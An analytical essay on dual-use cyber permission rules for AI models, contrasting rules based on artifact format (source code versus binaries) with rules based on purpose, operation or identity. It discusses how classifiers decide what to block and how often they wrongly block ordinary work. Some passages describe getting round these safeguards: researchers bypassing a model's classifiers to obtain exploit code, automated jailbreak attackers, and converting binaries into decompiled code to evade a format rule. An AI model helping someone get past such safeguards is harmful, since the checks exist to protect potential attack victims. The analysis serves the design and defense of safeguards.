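# Deciding dual-use permissions by type of artifact rather than by user intent

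## What a permission rule can look at

Most software exists both as source code, which people write and read, and as a binary, which a computer runs. A rule may permit someone to work on a program's source code but forbid the same work on its binary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, an AI model, describes a rule that lets the model look for security flaws in source code but not in compiled binaries.

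Under a format rule, permission depends on the type of artifact, meaning the kind of thing a request supplies or produces. Companies and governments write format rules for dual-use work, which is useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, uses "dual use" more narrowly, for items with both commercial and military or weapons-proliferation applications. Unlike format rules, other rules for the same kind of work depend on who the user is or what the user wants. The difference between the two forms of a program helps explain why anyone would prefer a format rule.

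### From source code to machine instructions

A processor cannot run source code directly. Hovemeyer (2023), in *Lecture 6*, of a Johns Hopkins course on computer systems, shows the translation on a small function in the programming language C, which multiplies a number by ten:

```c
long times10(long x) {
    long result =
        (x << 3) + (x << 1);
    return result;
}
```

The sign `<<` shifts a number's binary digits to the left, and each place doubles the number. So `x << 3` is eight times x, `x << 1` is twice x, and their sum is ten times x. The type `long` marks x as a whole number of a certain size. The names `times10` and `result` are for human readers.

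A program called a compiler translates this text into assembly code, a written notation for the processor's own instructions:

```
times10:
    leaq (%rdi,%rdi), %rax
    leaq (%rax,%rdi,8), %rax
    ret
```

Here `%rdi` and `%rax` are registers, small storage slots inside the processor, and x arrives in `%rdi`. The opening instruction adds x to itself and puts the sum in `%rax`. The next one adds eight times x to that, which makes ten times x, and `ret` returns to whatever part of the program called the function. An assembler then converts the three instructions into nine bytes:

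```
48 8d 04 3f 48 8d 04 f8 c3
```

Finally, a linker joins these bytes to the rest of the program and produces the binary, a file that the computer can execute. Legal texts call it "object code" and also use compilation to distinguish it from source code. BIS, for example, defines encryption source code as instructions that will perform encryption once someone compiles them, and encryption object code as the compiled program.

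The nine bytes do everything the five lines do, but they carry much less information. The variable `result` no longer exists, and the only hint of its type is the choice of instructions that handle 64 bits at a time. The compiler would have dropped any comment explaining the trick with the shifts. Function names sometimes survive. In an example from the notes for Harvard's CS 61, a systems programming course, the compiler's internal label `.L3` becomes a bare address, while the function's name stays in the file. Developers often strip those names too before they ship a product.

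Compilers also rewrite code to make it faster, and this erases the programmer's choices. *You can't fool the optimiser* (Godbolt, 2025) gives four functions that add two numbers in different ways, including one with a loop and one that calls itself. The compiler reduces all four to the same single instruction, so someone who has only that instruction cannot tell which version the programmer wrote.

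Decompilation produces readable source code from a binary. In *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation*, a review of 405 studies, Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026) explain that a decompiler does not generally recover the unique original source code. It uses what remains in the binary to build a higher-level version that is meant to behave the same way.

Behavior is the part that conventional tools recover best. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, another review, that decompilers such as Ghidra and Hex-Rays preserve what a program does at a low level, but that their output is hard to read because it is cluttered with unnatural jumps and broken-up types. They add that the tools can fail on heavily optimized or deliberately obscured programs. Where a decompiler cannot work out a name or a type, it prints a placeholder, such as `uVar1` for a variable or `undefined4` for a type (*When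 LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, 2026). Other errors are harder to notice. Hex-Rays frequently shows a pointer (the address of something elsewhere in memory) as an ordinary integer, which an analyst often has to correct by hand (*Beyond the Edge of Function*, 2025). Language models can now fill in plausible names and types, which reduces this work.

### Vulnerabilities and exploits

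Compilation removes a program's names and comments but keeps its mistakes. For example, a home router's login page might set aside 64 bytes of memory for a password and then copy in whatever the visitor types, without checking the length. A longer password overwrites neighboring memory. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability, such as an overlong password crafted to make the router run the attacker's instructions.

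The source code and the binary both lack the check. In the source code, a reader may find a variable called `password` and a copying command with no limit on it. In the binary, the reader finds bytes moving from one address to another and has to work out that they are a password. This is reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished product functions by examining it, whether by decompiling it or by running it and watching what happens.

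People outside the company that made a product can usually examine only its binaries. Operating systems and applications are generally in object code, according to *Source Code and Object Code*, a University of Washington glossary page on export rules. Kohli and colleagues list ordinary reasons for examining binaries, including malware analysis, software license checks, and "patch diffing", which means comparing a program before and after an update. Patch diffing is a good example of dual use because defenders can use it to learn what an update repaired, and attackers can use it to learn what is still broken on every device without the update.

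### Four things a rule can turn on

Suppose four people send an AI model the same request, to find the security flaws in a router's firmware (the software built into the device). The router's owner wants to know whether it is safe to keep using. The manufacturer wants to fix the flaws. A professional tester has a contract to look for them and report to a client. A thief wants to break into other people's home networks.

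A rule can depend on the artifact, which here means whether the firmware arrives as source code or as a binary. It can also depend on the operation, which is what the user wants done with the artifact. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) varies the operation while keeping the artifact, a private codebase, fixed. The requests escalate from a scan for syntax errors to a scan for vulnerabilities, then to exploits for any that are found, and finally to a search for live targets and an attack on them. The researchers rate the contribution to an attack as almost none for the syntax check and as full or nearly full for the last request.

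A purpose rule depends on what the user is trying to achieve, and an identity rule depends on who the user is, which is usually verified. The table applies a simple rule of each kind to the four people with the router.

| Who asks | What they usually have | Artifact: source code only | Operation: finding flaws, but no exploits | Purpose: defense only, if the purpose is known | Identity: vetted professionals only |
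|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Binary | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manufacturer | Source code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hired tester | Binary, or source code from the client | Depends on the client | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thief | Binary | No | Yes | No | No |

Only the purpose rule sorts all four correctly, and only because the table assumes that the purpose is known. The format rule stops the thief but also the owner, who has the same file. It would let the thief through if the manufacturer's source code had leaked or been published. The operation rule treats all four alike because they have asked for the same thing, though it would deny the thief a finished exploit. The identity rule refuses the owner, who has no professional credential. Accepting proof of purchase instead would not help much, since the thief can buy the same router in a shop.

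### What a machine can observe

An automated system that screens requests to an AI model (a classifier, in the usual term) has very uneven access to these four facts.

The artifact is the easiest thing for a permission rule to check, because the user has to hand it over. Compiled Linux programs, for instance, normally begin with the same four bytes, which are trivial to detect. Decompiler output is harder to classify because it is text that resembles source code, although it came from a binary. Placeholder names like `uVar1` reveal its origin, unless somebody has renamed them. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether to treat such text as source code or as a binary.

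The operation is also fairly visible. The request usually states it, and when the model works as an agent and runs commands itself, those commands can be inspected. Linder and colleagues stress segmentation as a weakness, since an attacker can split a job into small requests that each contribute little alone.

A system can only infer a user's purpose or take the user's word for it. Linder and colleagues conclude that true intent "cannot be reliably deduced in general" from the request. In their example, two prompts asked for a search of a company's cloud storage for files that seemed to contain passwords, then for the files to be downloaded and the logs erased. Only the preamble differed, but three leading language models refused one version and complied with the other. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber*, which announces a pilot program of vetted access, acknowledges the same difficulty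 with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a careful developer or from an intruder who had copied someone else's code.

A conversation doesn't establish who the user is. The system has only an account, which somebody must have linked to a person or company beforehand. Linder and colleagues suggest tiers of access, from basic registration up to the "know your customer" checks used in banking, with more permissive treatment for users who have proved more about themselves.

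An AI agent can sometimes gather facts itself instead of relying on what the user tells it. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) observes that models commonly use the address in a request to decide whether to help attack a website, without examining the site itself. The paper proposes that an agent first inspect the site's certificates and page content, then weigh what it finds alongside the user's stated intent. This would help when the target is a live device on a network, but much less when it is a firmware file on the user's own computer, because the file is the same whether a tester or a thief downloaded it.

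### Mixed rules, and rules on inputs and outputs

Few real rules use only one of the four. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) wrote a definition of access control for US federal agencies that bases each decision on attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and, in some cases, the surrounding conditions. US export law also combines several. BIS's *Part 732*, a guide to the regulations, lists five facts that determine an exporter's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. An item's place on the control list and its destination determine whether it ordinarily needs a license. But the prohibitions on bad end-users and bad end-uses apply to every item subject to the regulations, even those not on the list. Anthropic's rule is mixed as well. SecurityWeek reports that the company also prohibits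 exploit generation and runs a verification program for enterprises and researchers.

A "format rule" is a rule in which format decides the default. The test is whether the answer changes when a binary replaces the source code and the user, purpose and operation stay the same. If it does, the rule is a format rule, even if a verified user can get an exemption. The two cloud-storage prompts test for a purpose rule in the same way, and they show that the three models were following one that relied only on what the user said the purpose was.

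A format rule can also apply to either the input or the output of a request. An input rule restricts what the user may supply, such as a binary, while an output rule restricts what the system may return, such as a working exploit. If a user supplies source code, an input rule treats requests for a list of flaws, a repaired version or an exploit the same way. The choice of rule also matters for decompilation, which converts one format into another. A ban on binaries as input blocks a request to decompile the router's firmware, but a ban on exploits as output allows it. The user then has readable code, which a rule that admits source code may accept as input.

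## Anthropic's rule for source code and binaries

Anthropic introduced its distinction between source code and binaries in July 2026, as an exception to stricter safeguards it had built for another model, Claude Fable 5. Opus 5 inherited most of those safeguards.

### Four categories of cyber work

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only a small number of trusted organizations received Mythos 5. Fable 5 has classifiers that stop it from answering dangerous cyber requests. SC Media reported that these safeguards blocked every offensive task in Anthropic's launch tests, although the tests included no specific attempts to evade them.

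In a later post about the safeguards, Anthropic sorted cyber work into four categories and described how the classifiers should treat each one.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, moving stolen data to an attacker's devices | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorized break-in attempts), exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other models would miss | Block until the company can better limit access to known good actors |
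| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known vulnerabilities, incident response, malware reverse engineering | Allow, and treat any block as a likely error |

Prohibited work helps attackers far more than defenders. Security professionals routinely do high-risk work, and Anthropic writes that whether this work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorization. The company cannot establish either from a conversation, so it chose to block the whole high-risk category.

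Finding vulnerabilities can fall into either dual-use category, and the program's format doesn't determine which. Anthropic considers finding a flaw low-risk if other widely available models could also find it. If finding it would normally take a top security expert, Anthropic calls this "high-uplift" vulnerability finding and wants it blocked. The company's scale for grading jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) uses the same reasoning. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have given an attacker something no other tool offered, but today it would gain them nothing because every scanner detects the flaw.

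This test follows risk closely but is hard to apply. Nobody knows how difficult a vulnerability is to find until someone has found it, and the difficulty changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. A request to check code for security flaws doesn't show how hard those flaws are to find or what competing models can do.

### The safety margin

Classifiers also make mistakes, so Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for danger, and most of the dangerous ones score above 70. A company that blocks requests scoring above 70 will miss a dangerous one that scores 60. Lowering the threshold to 40 catches that request, but the margin between 40 and 70 also includes a lot of ordinary work, which gets blocked too.

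Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. It expected the false positives to frustrate users but accepted them so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because someone who finds a small gap in the classifiers will often reach only the probably harmless requests inside the margin, while the dangerous ones stay blocked.

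### The June directive

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several vulnerabilities for the researchers and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

The directive restricted access by identity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

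Anthropic's defense relied on its uplift test. The company found that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had reached only the safety margin. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with an additional classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests during routine coding and debugging more often than before.

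### The exception in Opus 5

Opus 5 followed on July 24. Its cyber safeguards block the same kinds of exchange as Fable 5's, except that the model may look for vulnerabilities in source code. This permission applies at every access level, including to unverified users. The safeguards still block looking for vulnerabilities in compiled binaries.

Anthropic justifies treating source code and binaries differently by who tends to search each for bugs. Finding bugs in source code is a core part of developing secure software, and the company wants both professional engineers and hobbyists to be able to do it. Searching a binary for them is "more commonly an offensive technique", so Anthropic blocks it, while conceding that people sometimes have innocent reasons to do it. The company also has a commercial reason, as it wants to help its coding customers write more secure code.

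The permission is substantial, because Opus 5 comes closest to the restricted Mythos 5 in finding vulnerabilities. With its safeguards off, Anthropic tested both models on about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects, asking each to find a flaw in fully patched software and then start building an exploit for it. Opus 5 caused at least a memory-safety crash on 79.4% of the targets, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. It was much weaker at exploits, gaining complete control of the program on 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. In effect, Anthropic lets everyone use Opus 5 to find vulnerabilities in source code only, and keeps exploit writing blocked.

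The new rule also treats software makers differently depending on what they publish. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the rule "favors those who only share their compiled binaries". Anyone can use Opus 5 to scan an open-source project, whether to help the project or attack it. A company that ships only binaries gets some protection from attackers who use Opus 5, but it also loses the outsiders who would have reported what they found. The company can still scan its own source code in private.

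### From probe to fallback

Anthropic enforces the rule in two stages. The first uses a probe, a small detector that runs on all of Opus 5's traffic. It checks the model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes a conversation, for patterns associated with harmful cyber work. When the probe flags something, the conversation goes to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the two results together determine whether to block. The larger classifier therefore processes only the flagged traffic.

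Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, then added attacks generated by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, since these could enable large-scale abuse. Anthropic mentions no separate check on the type of file a user supplies. Such a check would miss assembly code and decompiler output, which a trained classifier can in principle recognize from context. The drawback is that the classifier has to learn the boundary between source code and binaries, and will sometimes mistake one for the other.

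According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, a flagged request in the company's own apps (Claude.ai, Claude Code and Claude Cowork) goes by default to the older Opus 4.8. Developers who use the model in their own software through the API can turn on the same fallback, but without it, a flagged request fails.

Fallback limits the capability a user gets. The table shows by how much, using four of Anthropic's tests run with the safeguards off. OSS-Fuzz is the search through open-source projects described above. ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the Firefox test is similar but uses crashes in Firefox. CyScenarioBench simulates attacks with many dependent steps.

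| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox, working exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

None of these tests isolates the search for flaws in a binary without source code, so they give only a rough idea of the gap, which is wide for finding flaws and very wide for exploiting them.

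The router's owner in the earlier example has only the firmware binary. Opus 5's safeguards should flag a request to find the firmware's security flaws, and the request then goes to Opus 4.8. That model also has safeguards. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* described automatic blocks on prohibited and high-risk requests to models of its class. But its safeguards are looser, since Anthropic rates Opus 5's coverage of harmful requests far above that of earlier models outside the Fable line. The owner may well get an answer, though probably a worse one than Opus 5 could give.

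A thief with the same firmware gets the same treatment. This adds little risk because Opus 4.8 was already public when Anthropic adopted the arrangement for Fable 5, as CyberScoop noted at that launch, so the thief could have used the older model directly. Fallback also makes a mistaken block less harmful to honest users than an outright refusal would be, which makes a wide safety margin easier to defend.

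### What the measurements show

Anthropic tested the new rule on real traffic. It had a language model grade conversations about vulnerability discovery that its monitoring probes had picked out, and compared how often each model's safeguards blocked them. Opus 5's safeguards blocked searches for vulnerabilities in source code significantly less often than Fable 5's did, and searches in binaries only slightly less often.

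Anthropic does not explain this small fall, which is notable because the policy on binaries had not changed. One plausible cause is that some requests, such as those containing decompiled code, lie close to the boundary between source code and binaries, and a classifier trained to allow source code will also allow some of these. The sample also came from conversations that probes had already flagged, so it provides little evidence about searches of binaries that the probes missed.

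Overall, Anthropic expected the cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. The format exception doesn't explain all of that expected reduction. The company also revised its safeguards to trigger less often on defensive work such as patching known flaws and responding to incidents, which was already in the benign category. Thezvi suspects that the classifiers themselves also improved quite a bit.

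A second figure comes from FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult tasks that an AI model carries out on a computer's command line. The Anthropic system card reports these results from the company's own runs, with five attempts at each task:

| | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model that the classifiers flagged | 42% | 5% |
| Attempts with at least one flagged call | 26% | 4% |

This is a fall of 88% measured by calls and 85% measured by attempts, close to the company's general estimate. Thezvi treats the result as confirmation that false positives are down. It probably is, since the benchmark leans toward science and engineering tasks, such as physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proofs, and very few of these sound like hacking. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol triggered no safety classifiers on the same tasks.

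But the figures cover all the safety classifiers, and the benchmark also includes computational biology. Opus 5 had lighter biology safeguards than Fable 5, so some of the fall may be unrelated to cybersecurity, let alone binaries. The 42% is best read as a measure of how much ordinary technical work Fable 5's safeguards interrupted, and is a poor measure of what the format rule achieved.

Anthropic reports that Opus 5's classifiers flagged nearly the same share of harmful requests as Fable 5's, despite the looser safeguards. It also tested both models with an automated attacker that could make up to 400 calls per task and rewind and try again after each block. The attacker rarely succeeded against either model. Among outside testers, Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one task, using prompts tailored to it, while 10a Labs and Grayswan completed none.

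These results are encouraging for the safeguards as a whole, but they hardly test the distinction between source code and binaries. The task categories the company lists for its automated attacker are ransomware, data theft, exploitation of known vulnerabilities, remote control of infected machines and self-replication, all of which are prohibited whatever format the user supplies. To measure how well the format rule holds, a tester would have to try to get Opus 5 to find flaws in a binary, for example by converting it first, and count the successes.

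### A format rule inside an operation rule

Whether the code is source or binary determines the outcome for only one kind of request. The table shows what happens to several tasks under the published policy for Opus 5 when, as described earlier, a binary replaces the source code and everything else stays the same.

| Task | Source code | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for vulnerabilities | Allowed | Blocked |
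| Writing an exploit | Blocked | Blocked |
| Writing or debugging malware | Blocked | Blocked |
| Working out what a piece of malware does | Benign | Benign |

The rule depends first on what the user wants done. Whether the user provides source code or a binary matters only for vulnerability discovery, the top row. In the other three rows, the operation alone determines whether the request is allowed.

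The bottom row is awkward because malware analysts seldom have the source code, so they nearly always start from a binary. An analyst who opens a suspicious attachment in a decompiler sees the same kind of output as someone hunting for flaws in a router. The two are usually looking for different things, but sometimes they aren't. Analysts who want to recover files after a ransomware attack look for mistakes in the ransomware's encryption. This is malware reverse engineering, which Anthropic lists as benign, but it is also a search for a vulnerability in a compiled binary.

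In practice the benign label offers limited protection. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* warned that the company's classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on the generally available models. It told professionals to apply for the program, which loosens the safeguards for verified users. By December, the page listed malware analysis among the activities of the program's lowest tier. This is compatible with the benign label if the safety margin catches a good deal of malware analysis by mistake, but a mistaken block still stops an analyst without verified access.

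The October page also contained a condition missing from the system card. It said everyone could use the general models to find vulnerabilities in "your own source code". The word "own" makes permission depend on a fact about the user that the classifiers cannot check. A license notice with a company's name might suggest that the code isn't the user's, but code pasted by the company's own developers would carry the same notice.

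So the condition can guide honest users, and it may give Anthropic grounds to act against an account later, but it can have little effect on the classifier's decision. A strict version would also exclude some of what the system card describes as secure development, such as a volunteer checking a public library for flaws. Open-source software depends on strangers reading code that belongs to someone else. The December page dropped the phrase. It lists reviewing code, patching known issues and triaging security alerts as everyday work that needs no verification, but it doesn't list vulnerability discovery. "Review code" is broad enough to include it, though, and the page announces no change of policy.

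### Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic kept the rule when it replaced Opus 5. The safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, 2026, enforce the same cyber policy, according to the new model's system card. Enforcement is stricter, though, because Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin for the more capable model. Anthropic said it was working to reduce false positives. The safeguards could therefore block permitted requests to check source code more often than they did on Opus 5.

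The original exception came with a model that was weaker than Mythos 5 at exploitation. Opus 5.5 equals or beats Mythos 5.1, the restricted model of its time, on every cyber test in its system card. The policy stayed the same while the capability gap that had made it look cautious closed, so it now relies more on the wider margin and the block on exploits.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said that Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 all had conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work". This sounds stricter than the rule, but it is consistent with the exception for source code, since penetration testing, exploit development and searches of binaries are a large part of security professionals' work. The October help page, which dates from the same launch, allowed searching source code for vulnerabilities on the generally available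 models without singling out the Opus line, which suggests the exception had been extended to Fable by then.

Fable 5.2 came out in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as those of the previous model. The 55% figure has a different baseline from the 85% for Opus 5, so the two can't be combined. It also doesn't show how Fable 5.2 treats source code and binaries, because better classifiers alone can reduce blocks by that much. The best evidence that the source-code exception covers Fable 5.2 is still the general wording of the October help page, which is older than the model. The evidence is stronger for Opus 5.5, because its system card explicitly ties it to the policy of Opus 5.

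## The argument for treating format as a sign of risk

Anthropic blocks searches of binaries because it considers them more commonly offensive than searches of source code. A company could agree with that and still reject the rule. It might prefer to ask users what they are doing, or it might expect attackers to get round the block within a day. The full argument for a format rule has four premises:

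1. Misuse is more common among requests that involve one format than among requests that involve the other.
2. A request's format is easier to observe than the user's intent.
3. Changing the format costs misusers enough that many of them will not do it.
4. The harm that the rule prevents outweighs the legitimate work that it blocks.

The conclusion is that format should set the default. The argument is not specific to AI models. Justifying a law that let people export printed source code but not the same code on a disk would require the same premises.

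### How much a binary reveals

Anthropic's phrase "more commonly an offensive technique" could mean that most people who search binaries for flaws are attackers. It could also mean only that attackers make up a larger share of those people than of the people who search source code. The argument needs only this weaker claim, and the two claims come far apart when misuse is rare. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows why:

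posterior odds of misuse = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the ratio of malicious requests to legitimate ones across all formats. The likelihood ratio is the share of malicious requests that involve a binary, divided by the share of legitimate requests that do. Multiplying the two gives the odds that a request involving a binary is malicious.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives 10,000 requests to look for vulnerabilities and 100 of them are malicious. Of the malicious requests, 60% involve binaries, compared with 10% of the legitimate ones. All the other requests involve source code.

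| | Malicious | Legitimate | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 60 | 990 | 5.7% |
| Source code | 40 | 8,910 | 0.4% |
| All requests | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

The prior odds that a request is malicious are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio for a request about a binary is 60% divided by 10%, which is 6, so the posterior odds are 6 to 99, or 1 to 16.5. A request about a binary is about 13 times as likely to be malicious as a request about source code, so the weaker claim clearly holds. But 94% of the requests the rule blocks are legitimate.

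Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Blocking binaries stops 60 malicious requests but also 990 legitimate ones, so it does more good than harm only if one misuse is more than 16.5 times as harmful as one wrongful block. This break-even figure is the reciprocal of the posterior odds of misuse. It rises quickly as misuse becomes rarer, and would be 166.5 if only 10 of the 10,000 requests were malicious.

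In practice, Anthropic does not know the real values of the 60% and 10% figures. It reasons that searches of binaries skew toward "attackers without source code access", but many defenders lack that access too, and attackers can also read open-source code. If legitimate users brought binaries 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio would fall to 2 and the break-even would rise to 49.5. The premise requires only a ratio above 1, but a ratio barely above 1 makes the final premise, about harm, very hard to satisfy. Establishing the size of the ratio requires evidence about what attackers and defenders actually use.

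### Format, intent and content

Any user can easily claim a good purpose. If 95% of malicious requests and 95% of legitimate ones come with a claim of authorization, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability that a request is malicious. A malicious user can also disguise the format, but has to do some work on the material itself.

However, a system can judge a request by its technical content instead of its format or the user's intent. Linder and colleagues had experts do this while ignoring what users said they wanted. The experts rated the contribution to an attack, how harmful that attack could be, the expertise the answer would show, its benefit to defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. They disagreed only slightly about the contribution. So content is observable, as format is, and it is more closely related to the harm.

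The content of a request often fails to distinguish between requesters, such as the four who ask for the flaws in the same router. Format can still help tell them apart. The rating for how often legitimate users make a request comes closest to doing this, since Linder and colleagues treat rarity as a hint of malice. But it covers only half of the likelihood ratio, and a request that is rare among defenders can be just as rare among attackers.

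A company can also combine format with other signs. Suppose some other feature is five times as common among malicious requests about binaries as among legitimate ones. For a request with that feature, the odds of misuse rise from 6:99 to 30:99, or a 23% chance. Evidence of good faith lowers the odds in the same way, so format should set only a default.

### Rules and standards

Lawmakers face a similar choice when they regulate driving. They can set a limit of 55 miles an hour, or they can require a reasonable speed and let a court decide afterwards what was reasonable. Legal theorists call the first a rule and the second a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by whether the law is given its content before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards.

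Kaplow argues that a rule takes more work to write than a standard because somebody has to settle the details in advance. A standard takes more work to use because people have to guess what it requires and every court has to work it out again. A rule is therefore better when the same situation comes up often. People are also more likely to obey a law if they can easily find out what it means.

Screening requests to an AI model is highly repetitive, which favors using a rule. A format rule is also predictable if the classifier applies it accurately. The router's owner knows before starting work that the firmware is a binary, but cannot predict how a classifier will judge the owner's intentions.

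The drawback is that such rules match actual risk poorly. A 55-mph speed limit forbids driving faster on an empty road, even when it would be safe, but allows 55 in dangerous fog. In the invented example, the format rule blocks 990 legitimate requests about binaries and allows 40 malicious requests about source code.

This poor fit comes from the rule's simplicity, and a rule need not be simple. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats how finely a law distinguishes between cases as a separate choice from when it does so. Anthropic could write exceptions in advance for malware analysis or for products whose makers have gone out of business. Kaplow (1995), in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, notes that more complex rules control behavior better but are harder to understand and apply, and that some people will not bother to learn them. A classifier can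 probably apply a longer rule than a driver can. The harder problem is that an exception for malware analysis depends on what the user wants the binary for, which is the question that using format was meant to avoid.

Even a detailed rule can treat nearly identical requests differently. Fox and Goldin (2020), in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law*, observe that the law is full of lines where a small change in someone's circumstances leads to very different treatment. Similarly, renaming the placeholders in decompiler output hardly changes the program but may turn a blocked request into a permitted one.

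A later reply to Kaplow, *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014), considers a regulator that wants banks to hold more capital but does not know what this would cost them. With a standard, the regulator can see how much capital the banks choose to hold, infer their costs, and then set the requirement. This often works when there are many small banks. But a single large bank can deliberately hold too little, knowing that the regulator will not want to impose an expensive correction. A rule set in advance prevents this.

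A company that screens AI requests also doesn't know what each user wants or how much a block would harm them. The immunity of rules would be valuable here, but it is limited. Kotowski and colleagues assume perfect enforcement, which leaves out the main danger for a format rule, that people will satisfy its wording by changing the form of what they do.

### Who pays to convert

Tax lawyers have long known how to change form without changing substance. Until the mid-1990s, the United States used four features to decide whether an unincorporated business owed the extra tax on corporations. One was whether the business would survive the loss of a member. Weisbach (1999), in *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law*, explains how easily lawyers could get the answer they wanted. The company would formally dissolve if a member died or went bankrupt, but the members could agree to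 prevent the dissolution. The business carried on as before, the government lost the tax, and the money spent on lawyers and reorganization produced nothing.

The Treasury then dropped the four features and relied mainly on whether a company's shares trade publicly. Weisbach considers this test harder to avoid because a company that needs the stock market cannot easily give it up to save tax.

How easily people can get round a rule depends on more than its wording. *Frictions as a constraint on tax planning* (Schizer, 2001) compares two tax rules with the same statutory language. One worked better because of "frictions", meaning constraints outside the tax law that made it harder to avoid. For a format rule, the friction is the money, time and skill needed to turn one type of artifact into another.

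A friction can also do more harm than good. The tax scholar Daniel Shaviro joked that the government might as well make a company's finance chief perform 20 back-somersaults in the tax office at midnight on April Fool's Day, if this deterred enough tax schemes to justify the wasted effort. Osofsky (2013), in *Who's Naughty and Who's Nice?*, sets a stricter test. A friction must burden abusers more than other people, and it must make abusers stop rather than carry on despite the burden. Its benefits must also outweigh the total burden on everyone.

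A format rule may well burden the wrong people more. A professional attacker uses a decompiler routinely, while the router's owner may never have heard of one, so the work of conversion could stop the owner but not the attacker. Osofsky finds a similar fault in flexible spending accounts, which let American employees set aside untaxed pay for certain expenses but make them forfeit whatever they don't spend. The forfeiture may deter tax planning, but it does the most harm to people who are less sophisticated about such decisions.

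In the rule's defense, many would-be attackers are unskilled, and a capable model would help them most. Decompiled code is an imperfect copy, so an attacker who converts a binary may get worse answers than one who has the original source code. How much worse depends on the quality of the decompiler.

In the invented example, suppose half of the 60 blocked misusers convert their material and submit it as source code. The rule now stops only 30 of them but still blocks 990 legitimate requests. The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 3, and the break-even doubles from 16.5 to 33. Legitimate users may convert as well, which reduces their losses:

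| Who converts | Misuses stopped | Legitimate loss, in wrongful blocks | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 990 | 16.5 |
| Half of the misusers | 30 | 990 | 33 |
| Half of both groups, at no cost | 30 | 495 | 16.5 |
| Half of both groups, if converting costs a legitimate user a fifth as much as a block | 30 | 594 | 19.8 |
| Everyone, at no cost | 0 | 0 | None |

When both groups convert at the same rate and without effort, the break-even returns to 16.5, but the rule prevents only half as much misuse. If everyone converts, it prevents none, and any effort legitimate users spend on conversion is wasted.

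These figures are based on the assumption that every misuse is equally harmful, which probably makes the rule look better than it is. Linder and colleagues point out that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm, and that the risk is often concentrated among a few highly capable attackers. Those attackers are the most likely to convert. If the 30 misusers who convert would have done 90% of the harm, the rule prevents only a tenth of it. The average misuse would then have to be 165 times as harmful as a wrongful block to justify the rule.

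### Weighing the two mistakes

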